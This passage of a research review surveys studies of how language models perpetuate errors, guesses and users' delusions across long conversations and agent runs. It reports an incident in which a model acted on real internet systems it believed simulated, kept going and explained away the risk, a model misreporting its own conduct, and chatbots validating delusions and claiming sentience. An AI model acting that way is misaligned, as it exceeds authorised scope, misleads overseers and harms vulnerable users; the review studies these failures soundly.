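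This may be an ownership effect, but the two versions differed in more than the speaker. The earlier reply answered the same yes-or-no question, so the model could repeat it, whereas the user's statement was an opinion that the model had to turn into an answer. An experimenter could remove this difference by attributing the same yes-or-no reply to another assistant.

Nam and colleagues also gave seven small open-weight models difficult science questions with four options. They planted a wrong option chosen at random, so even the "assistant" errors were not the model's own mistakes. They then counted how many of the model's wrong answers repeated the planted one. With three wrong options, 33% of wrong answers would match the planted one if it had no influence.

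| Model | User made the error once | Error in two of the model's replies | In five | In ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 87% | 90% | 94% |

According to the paper's summary, more than 75% of wrong choices repeated the planted mistake, but this was true for all seven models only after ten repetitions. The effect of who made the error also varied by model. For three models, one error from the user had more influence than two in the model's own replies, and for the other four it had less.

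The models' answers became more uniform as well. The researchers asked each question 50 times and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of attempts that chose option i. Entropy is 2 if the model picks all four options equally often, and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.86 without a planted answer, 0.46 after two, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. One error from the user lowered it to 0.38.

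This rising certainty is a form of amplification, since repeating a random option adds no evidence for it. But it can happen without the model defending its earlier answers. If the same question has received the same reply ten times in a transcript, the obvious eleventh reply is the same one. The answers also became more uniform when the planted option was correct.

Models repeated their earlier responses even on open-ended questions with no right or wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different responses in 50 attempts at one set of questions from real users. The average fell to 8 when the conversation already showed one of its own earlier responses five times, and to 28 when the user instead suggested that response once. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, so large models differ a lot in how strongly they imitate their context.

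Nam and colleagues reduced the damage by training small models on conversations with planted errors. The trained models were better at ignoring a wrong answer in the context, but not necessarily at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts. To avoid a planted error, a model needs only the ability it had before it read the error, but a model that makes its own mistake may be unable to solve the problem.

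### Cleaning the record without fixing the error

If a model imitates the mistakes in its context, deleting them should help when they have no effect outside the conversation, as with a wrong answer in a running total. But an *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can also leave a wrong entry in a database or a calendar, and deleting the mistake from the agent's history doesn't correct that entry.

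In the main task of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. The researchers stopped 319 of these tasks about two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had made a wrong entry. They edited the record of the agent's work but left the grid unchanged, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. They then checked up to three squares that had been empty or wrong when the task resumed.

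| What the new agent read | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original record, including the wrong entry | 50.1% |
| A cleaned record in which the agent had made the correct entry | 43.7% |
| The original record and a note with no information | 50.6% |
| The original record and a note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |

Correcting the mistake in the record made the agents less successful than leaving it in view. If the agents were simply copying from the record, the correction would have helped, because it replaced the wrong value with the right one. A more plausible explanation is that agents use the record to see what remains to be done, so they have little reason to return to a square it shows as correctly filled. That can't explain everything, since most of the loss was on squares that the correction did not mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation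 for this.

Their result is compatible with the running-sum experiment. They corrected one entry in a record of several hundred messages, whereas Sinha and colleagues made up to 100% of the earlier answers wrong. A single mistake gives a model much less of a pattern to imitate.

Most of the informative note's benefit came from the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note containing only that value raised the score by 11.7 points over the original record, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. Identifying an error is evidently not enough to repair it, as GPT-OSS-20B's rejected drafts also suggest.

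In a second experiment, the researchers stopped agents just after they had changed an app's database. They then kept the change or undid it and, independently, showed the agent a message that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had been undone, agents completed 28% of tasks after a success message, compared with 45% after a failure message. When it had been kept, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. Agents could check the database, but many relied on the message. When the change was a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

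Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for apparent authorship. The helpful note came in a user's message, while the cleaned entry appeared as the agent's own action. Models might accept a correction more readily from a user, and this alone could favour the note. In the grid task, the agents were also continuing work by two other models, which the transcript presented as their own. One of the follow-up experiments they propose would give the added note the same apparent author as the version it is compared with.

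### How far imitation goes

Imitation explains more of these results than commitment does. It accounts for new mistakes in unrelated additions, solutions that resemble a rejected draft by someone else, and harmless replies that a model repeats almost word for word. The model is not defending a choice it made earlier in any of these cases. The stance test by Nam and colleagues is the only comparison here that suggests an ownership effect, but its two versions were not closely matched.

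Copying alone is too simple an explanation, because models evidently also respond to what a context implies about its speakers and their situation. The agents that read a cleaned record acted as if somebody had already put the correct entry in the grid, instead of copying it there themselves. They used the record as evidence about the world. In the hidden-answer experiment, Gemma no longer stuck with a visible answer when the prompt attributed it to another model, although the letter to copy was the same.

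### A false premise in a real incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its models reached real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In two of the incidents, the models treated the real internet as part of the simulation in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 did so most persistently, over more than 1,800 actions.

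Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool result to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly described the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of its actions as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

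Those figures exaggerate the effect of the context, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, and nobody had asked the model during the incident. In a second test, which removes that difference, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked each time whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model had settled on its plan, then fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions, and later almost to zero. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript a second time to save space, although it had fallen after the first.

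The premise came from the instructions, so the model's adherence to it shows persistence rather than an ownership effect. The model also added to the premise. The prompt had ruled out internet access, so when the model found an internet anyway, it decided that the organisers must have built "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It also mistook automatic security scanners run by outside companies for scripted characters in the exercise.

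Training may have made Mythos 5 more likely to conclude that it was in a simulation. Many of the websites it used in training were imitations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. But the separate copies of the model had the same training and judged most of the evidence real, so something in the transcript must also have contributed.

Making the setting look more real changed what the model said more than what it did. Adding evidence that the setting was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only a plain statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it.

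Anthropic suspected that the model continued mainly because it had already started. When researchers inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in the context. It did so in 55% of reruns when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The reminder may also have become less effective because it was no longer the latest message. A rerun with neutral text in place of the model's own turns would show how much that matters.

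One test found behavior close to human self-justification. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm but was going ahead anyway, the researchers asked it why. It withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimated probability that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, with no new evidence. A person who wanted to continue might do the same to feel better about it. A model writing the next line for a speaker who is continuing anyway would also need a reason for the speaker to give, and denying the risk is the easiest.

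The other model that believed it was in a simulation, an unreleased research model, admitted its mistake much more readily. It had also misread the evidence, calling 31% of it real when a separate copy called 66% real. But it at least partly agreed every time researchers asked whether it had been biased. The wording of its own reasoning strongly influenced what it did next. The original run had recognised a real company and stopped, but only 5.5% of reruns from that point did so within ten actions. All of them stopped when the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, and none did when the statement called it simulated.

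## Early guesses in conversations where details arrive late

Researchers planted many of the errors in those long tasks. In ordinary conversations, models make their own errors, often because a user asks for something before giving all the details and the model guesses the rest. The guess is already in the context when the user gives the missing details.

### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 600 tasks that a model would normally receive in one message and split each into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added a detail. GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and rewording it to fit the conversation. The tested model could ask questions, discuss the task or attempt an answer. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces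 ran out, so a model often had several chances.

In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the melting comes last, so a model might already have answered 3 hours from the rate and the target. If it then adjusts that answer instead of starting again, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2 hours. This would be wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. The first answer was reasonable given the information available, and the mistake was to adjust it instead of recalculating from the start.

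Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times on 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores were on average 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1's scores out of 100 were typical:

| Task | Original task in one message | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
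| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

When details arrived late, the performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, dropped about as much as that of the other models. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models' replies, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

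The researchers also measured a model's best performance separately from its reliability. For each task, they defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the model's ten scores, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the task lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. They concluded that the models can still do the tasks but often make mistakes during the conversation.

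This contrast comes partly from the definitions. Four of the six kinds of task have only two possible scores, 0 for a wrong answer and 100 for a right one. A model that solves such a task in two runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. Its success rate could therefore fall from 100% to 20% without any loss of aptitude.

The unreliability is real, though. Turning the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice down to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole task at once, but left it at around 30 when the task came in pieces. A small difference in an early reply can evidently change the rest of the conversation.

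### What the controls rule out

The middle column of the table comes from the main control, in which the model received all the pieces as a list in one message. Across the 15 models, scores in this version averaged 95% of those for the original wording, so cutting up and rewording the tasks explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split the same 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, and performance fell even with two.

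Another version of the experiment comes closer to measuring narrative lock-in. After giving the last piece of the task, the user restated every piece in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four kinds of task, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when it received the list of pieces with no earlier conversation. The final message contained the whole task, so the model no longer had to gather details from several turns. The earlier conversation is the obvious cause of the remaining gap of about 14 points.

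Laban and colleagues attribute the loss partly to models answering too early and then relying on those answers, so that later answers accumulate assumptions and grow longer. But they did not test whether removing the early answers eliminates the loss.

### Results on models from 2026

The problem has shrunk only a little. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

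Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of the tasks and scored only the final answer. The average over eight models was 91.7% for the whole task and 55.4% for the same task in pieces. These are the figures for four of the models, with the whole task first:

| Model | Maths | Python | Databases | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
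| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 56% | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

Programming performance has nearly recovered, perhaps because developers now train models heavily on long coding conversations. The database results look odd because five of the eight models, though very different in strength, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. This suggests that something in the test stops any model from doing better, such as details that go missing when the simulated user rewords them. Chen and colleagues did not run the version with all the pieces in one message, which would have shown whether this was happening.

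They were mainly interested in users who consider changing their minds. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. The user suggests making it 2 and then either drops the idea or confirms it. Average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4% after a dropped suggestion and to 49.9% after a confirmed one. Two questions about the number of bags, which changed nothing, also lowered accuracy, to 51.0%, so the extra turns alone may explain just over half of the first loss and about four fifths of the second.

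Some of the errors look like persistence. Claude Sonnet 5 had to work out what remained of a $2,400 salary after savings and a car payment. The user confirmed a change in the car payment from 20% to 21%, but the model still used 20%. Such errors were not the most common kind. When the user confirmed a change, the old value appeared in 31% of the new errors. When the user dropped a proposed change, the rejected value appeared in 60% of them. (Some of these replies may have mentioned the value without using it.) Neither persistence with an earlier answer nor sycophancy explains the rejected value's influence well, because the user had suggested the value and then withdrawn it. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points when a single message contained the task, the suggestion and its rejection, before the model had written anything.

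The loss is much smaller for factual questions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require combining several facts into pieces and gave ten models documents from various search systems. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7. Without documents, the models lost 4.0 points. They lost 2.5 points even when all the pieces were in one message, so rewording the questions caused more of the loss than spreading them across a conversation.

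### Removing the model's earlier replies

If early guesses lower accuracy, deleting them should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a short note that the model had responded. On 103 of the split maths problems, this recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the newly solved problems, the models had previously relied on a detail they had invented several turns earlier.

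*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) repeated this test on more kinds of task:

| Tasks | With the model's replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths problems | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Hard Python tasks | 15.8% | 73.7% |
| Hard database tasks | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Hard software-tool tasks | 34.8% | 82.6% |
| All 107 database tasks | 56.1% | 69.2% |

In the first four rows, GPT-5-mini answered the last message of the same recorded conversations with and without its earlier replies. The researchers picked tasks that the model usually failed when its replies were visible, which exaggerates the benefit of removing them. The last row avoids this bias by including every database task. It tests GPT-5.4 mini, which gained 13 points when its replies were removed. That model scored only 63.6% when all the pieces were joined in one message, which supports the suspicion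 that some of these tasks lose information when they are split into pieces.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user messages from 150 logged ChatGPT conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then looked for *context pollution*, meaning errors or habits of style carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of the answers (14.3%), from 59 conversations. The researchers checked only some of these by hand.

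The most common form, with 39 cases, was labelled *intent override*: the model follows its earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version instead. In another 30 cases, the model carried over code that no longer fitted. One user asked for a program using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug. In 27 cases, the model repeated a false fact from an earlier reply.

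Like the lighthouse conversation, intent override is evidence against sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would follow the user's new instruction. But ignoring an instruction doesn't necessarily show commitment to an earlier answer. Qwen3-4B may have continued the pattern of its previous replies, which all contained code.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether context length alone caused the problem. In the 96 cases from the three main categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, either from Wikipedia or from random programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer found pollution in any of them. That result was almost guaranteed, since an answer can hardly repeat a false fact from a reply that has been removed. In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 accepted the unrelated text as its own but still rejected it, calling it garbage and apologising that "something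 clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

A better test removes one passage at a time. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* did this with 111 passages from models' replies in 30 split-task conversations, rerunning the last turn many times with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But removing any one of 16 passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, with some removals raising it and others lowering it. Chance alone would produce about nine changes that large. A few passages therefore seem to cause most of the loss in accuracy.

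None of these experiments measures the effect of labeling a reply as the model's own, because deleting the reply removes both its content and the label.

### When the model needs its earlier replies

The split tasks are an ideal case for deleting the model's replies because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In many real conversations, the user's messages depend on those replies. One user in the logs asked for references and then wrote that the second one did not work, which can't be understood without the model's list. Huang and colleagues found that about 36% of later messages could stand alone. In real conversations, removing all of the model's replies made its answers somewhat worse, while replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full text.

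Deleting a model's earlier turns can make it fail when those turns hold the results of its tool use. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, three models handling support for a simulated telephone company solved 68% to 79% of customers' problems with the full history and none without their own earlier turns. Those turns contained the only record of what the tools had found, so without them the models repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, keeping only the user's messages reduced errors that the model had introduced itself in one type of task, but in another the model's replies helped it remember inconspicuous requirements.

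### Repairing the conversation

Repair methods are meant to remove the bad guess and keep the rest. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes one called AC3, which has a second model summarise the task from the user's messages alone, then compares the assistant's replies with that summary. If it finds a problem, the strongest version of AC3 replaces the whole conversation with the summary and a note of the work it judged correct. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 75.7% on the 107 database tasks and from 83% to 92% on 100 Python tasks. The gains on maths are harder to interpret, because about half of the second model's notes on those problems already contained the answer.

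When the researchers instead shortened the conversation by asking a model to summarise it faithfully, accuracy on the database tasks did not improve. The summaries repeated the mistakes, and the researchers found no mention of an error by the assistant in the 340 they checked.

The second model also had to summarise the task before seeing the assistant's replies. When it could read them while writing the summary, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on the hard maths problems, below the 60% the assistant achieved without help, and from 53% to 11% on hard Python tasks. Telling the second model to rely only on what the user had asked for did not solve the problem. These were single runs on small sets of tasks, but the drops are large. They suggest that a wrong answer can mislead a model that is only reviewing the conversation, with no answer of its own to defend. Reasoning models also tended to be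 misled by other models' faulty drafts.

AC3 did not help with the telephone company's customers, for whom every version scored below the full history. In real conversations, GPT-5-mini usually rated AC3's answers above those written with the full history, but other judge models did not always rate AC3 above simple deletion.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to identify the faulty turn itself. Their method, Loci, treats a conversation as a series of recorded answers that narrow down what the user wants. When the user rejects the model's proposal, at least one of those records is probably wrong. Let b(x) be the probability that the user wants x, and let ℓᵢ(x) be 1 if x fits record i and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that record i wrongly excluded what the user wants is

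cᵢ = Σ b(x) [1 − ℓᵢ(x)].

Suppose a model guessing an animal has recorded that it is a bird, can fly and lives in Antarctica. It guesses a skua, which is wrong. The remaining candidates are an emperor penguin, an Adélie penguin, a sparrow and a seal, all equally likely at the start. Assume each record has a 90% chance of being right. Each penguin contradicts only the record about flying, and the sparrow contradicts only the one about Antarctica, so all three get a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The seal contradicts the records about flying and being a bird, so it gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Adding the weights of the candidates that contradict each record and dividing by the total of 0.252 gives a 68% chance that "can fly" is wrong, 32% for "lives in Antarctica" and 4% for "is a bird".

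Loci deletes a record if this probability is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise leaves it alone. In guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative in each category. Starting over took about 42 extra turns on average, compared with 8 for Loci.

Morosini and colleagues also asked Llama to find its own faulty records. When both methods checked each suspected record with the user, Loci needed 41% fewer extra turns than Llama on average. The researchers suggest that the original misunderstanding may also distort the model's diagnosis. But they did not ask Llama to find another model's errors, so Llama may just be bad at this kind of reasoning. Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want and assumes the user does not change their mind. Those conditions fit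 a hotel booking much better than an essay or advice.

Training can reduce the problem without changes to the conversation. Chen and colleagues had a model generate answers from the full dialogue and trained it to match the word probabilities of a copy that saw only the final version of the task. Average accuracy across four small and medium-sized models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems after a rejected suggestion fell from 38% to 23%.

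## Long conversations built on a user's delusion

In the split tasks, the user wanted a correct answer, so a model didn't please the user by keeping a wrong guess. But a person with a delusion, a false belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, often wants the model to agree. If the model agrees, its agreement becomes part of the context and can shape its later replies. Narrative lock-in and sycophancy then both lead the model to keep agreeing, and a reader can't tell from the transcript which one is the cause.

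Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Some ended up in hospital, and some died. The press calls this "AI psychosis". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, consider the term an overstatement, because the cases typically involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a psychotic illness. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Among 900 million users, that would be about 630,000 people, but nobody knows how many would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

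### One delusion, five models

Nicholls and colleagues tested how the amount of earlier conversation changes a model's reply to the same message. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT website. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that the world is a computer simulation and, by the end, that he could edit reality. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

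The researchers then gave five other models none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it, followed by new messages from Lee. Twelve of the messages were the same at all three lengths. In one, Lee reports that his reflection moved independently, and in another he wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help. The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much of the conversation the model had been given.

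| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

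The changes in the table are approximate, because the published averages add up only if the scores for the full history include three messages that the shorter versions lacked. On the 12 shared messages, more history significantly raised risk for GPT-4o and Gemini, and significantly raised safety for Claude and GPT-5.2. Grok's increase in risk narrowly missed significance (p = .052).

This result counts against a universal tendency to escalate. All five models received the same story, with the same replies in their own turns, and two became more likely to challenge it. How strongly an earlier story influences a model must therefore depend heavily on how developers trained it.

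A longer history also contains more evidence that Lee is unwell, and the two safer models rightly took it into account. When Lee asked for experiments to prove that the world was a simulation, GPT-5.2 with no history offered some perceptual tests. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed and self-reinforcing.

GPT-4o moved the other way when Lee asked whether it was conscious. With no history, it denied having any consciousness or emotions, but after reading the whole conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". Gemini at first denied sending thoughts directly into Lee's head and later confirmed it. Lee's message was the same each time, so sycophancy toward that message alone can't explain the change. But the history also contained more evidence of what Lee hoped to hear, which a sycophantic model would use.

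GPT-5.0 Instant, which was not one of the five models tested, wrote all the replies attributed to them. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a delusional story placed in their own turns, but can't show whether they would commit more strongly to one they had built themselves. Nicholls and colleagues also didn't attribute the same replies to another assistant, which would have measured whether models commit more strongly to replies presented as their own.

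Even so, Claude and GPT-5.2 treated the replies as their own. Claude told Lee that it had failed him, and GPT-5.2 apologised for not redirecting him sooner. In Staw's account of escalation, responsibility for a bad decision makes people defend it, but these models took responsibility and changed course. That may have been easier because the replies were unlike anything they would have written. Models this cautious might never have produced such a conversation.

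In a final message, the researchers told each model that Lee was invented and asked how well it had done. Gemini admitted that it had reinforced the delusions. GPT-4o insisted that it had steadily promoted "mental well-being and stability". GPT-4o's answer looks like self-justification, but the model may not have recognised the harm, since it showed almost no concern for Lee however long the conversation history was.

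The researchers collected only one reply from each model to each message at each length. They generated five more replies in two of these cases and found little change in the model's position. A larger problem is that the story grew more extreme as it grew longer, so a long conversation about something harmless might have had no effect on any of the models.

### Agreeing with a delusion and adding to it

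The raters scored validation and elaboration separately. Validation means accepting Lee's premise as true, and elaboration is a form of amplification in which the model adds delusional content that he had not supplied. GPT-4o averaged 2.13 for validation and 1.44 for elaboration, so it mostly confirmed what Lee already believed. Grok averaged 2.49 and 2.08. With the full history, Gemini scored 2.67 on both. GPT-5.2 hardly ever elaborated (0.05).

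Gemini often added to the story to restrain Lee. When he concluded that he and the AI were the only conscious minds, it replied that other people were real but that the simulation was not currently rendering them at full resolution. It urged him to keep taking his medication to protect his ability to record glitches. When he hinted at suicide as a way of leaving the simulation, it argued against this using only the simulation's supposed rules. Nicholls and colleagues point out that such an argument fails once the user decides that the model has misunderstood the rules.

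Gemini opposed several of Lee's conclusions while continuing to build the world they came from, as an author might when disagreeing with a character. Sycophancy alone would have led it to accept those conclusions too, so this is the experiment's best evidence that the story itself influenced its responses. Sycophancy may still have contributed, because Gemini never challenged the belief that mattered most to Lee and may have objected only to dangerous actions.

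Flattery explained little, since the models didn't often praise Lee and some of the most harmful replies contained no praise at all. But Nicholls and colleagues counted only praise as sycophancy and scored agreement with the delusion as validation. Agreeing with a false belief because the user holds it is also sycophantic, so the low scores for praise don't rule out sycophancy as an explanation.

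When Lee's message about the mirror, written in the style of a horror story, opened the conversation, Grok confirmed that a double was haunting him and told him to perform a ritual with an iron nail and a psalm read backwards. There were no earlier replies that could have committed it to the haunting. In the short written reasoning for some of its most harmful replies, Grok described the user as seeming to role-play, but it never checked with him whether he was.

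### Distress that models recognise and don't act on

Lee was both deluded and distressed, and a model might mishandle either. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used 4,200 simulated conversations to separate the two. They based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases and had a language model play each for 16 turns. The users became steadily more distressed and talked about harming themselves or others in the last four turns. Each user had two versions that went through the same stages of distress, but only one had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was a god or that they were a prophet.

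Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. Another language model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

The delusion also affected whether models suggested outside help. OLMo 3 7B suggested it at least once during the last four turns in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B instead suggested it more often when the user was deluded. As in the experiment with Lee, similar material made some models more careful and others less careful.

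The weaker models detected the user's distress. In separate runs, Aquilina and colleagues had each model assess the user's distress before it replied. In the last four turns, the models reported moderate distress in 88% to 99% of cases with a delusion and in 94% to 100% of cases without one. The researchers call the difference between what models recognise and what they do the *recognition–intervention gap*.

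Part of this gap could arise because nobody asked the models about distress in the ordinary runs, so they may not have considered it. Similarly, Mythos 5 rarely considered whether its targets were real until researchers asked. But asking the models to assess distress first did not solve the problem. It multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36 when there was no delusion, but by about 0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97 when there was one, which is almost no improvement. The models could identify the distress and then immediately write a reply that ignored the danger.

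The model became clearly less likely to affirm delusions only when it first judged whether the user was deluded and then wrote itself advice on how to respond. Summarising the conversation before replying made matters worse and cut the odds of suggesting outside help to 0.61 times their usual value. The researchers suspect that the model rehearses the delusion when it summarises. Similarly, faithful summaries of split-task conversations repeated the assistant's mistakes.

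Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a model leaves unchallenged adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. In conversations involving a delusion, longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer suggestions of outside help (−0.44). In conversations without one, the correlation was weakly positive (+0.26).

Debt is only one possible explanation for that correlation. A model that is poor at spotting delusions will accept more premises and suggest help less often, even if its earlier replies have no influence on its later ones. A persuasive user could also produce the same pattern. Testing for debt would require keeping the user's messages fixed and replacing the model's accepting replies with sceptical ones. Unlike the five models talking to Lee, these models wrote their own side of the conversation, but the researchers did not test whether the same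 words from another speaker would have had the same effect.

### What real chat logs show

Unlike Lee and the 30 fictional users, the 19 people studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) are real. They or their families said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Their chat logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 behaviours, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 78% of a sample.

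The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Most of their messages showed markers of sycophancy, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

Some of the behaviour clearly follows the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Sycophancy would produce this pattern, but so would continuing a love story. The increase in sentience claims is more informative, because the chatbot was adding a claim about itself that was not necessarily in the user's message. But many of these users also wanted the chatbot to be sentient, so the added claim may have been another way to please them.

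Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one that didn't, accounting for how far into the conversation the message came. Claims of sentience predicted longer conversations too.

These correlations can't show that the chatbot's words kept people talking. Someone already attached to a chatbot will both write to it for longer and draw romantic replies from it. Romantic role-play may also take more messages than a request for a recipe. The researchers acknowledge that such messages could promote heavy use or result from it. The analysis also uses a message's content to predict how much longer the conversation will last, so it doesn't test whether a long context makes a model worse.

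All 19 people in the sample had come to harm, and most logs came from people who volunteered, many of them through a support group. Without logs from people who talked to the same chatbots for as long and stayed well, nobody can tell which of these behaviours are specific to delusional conversations.

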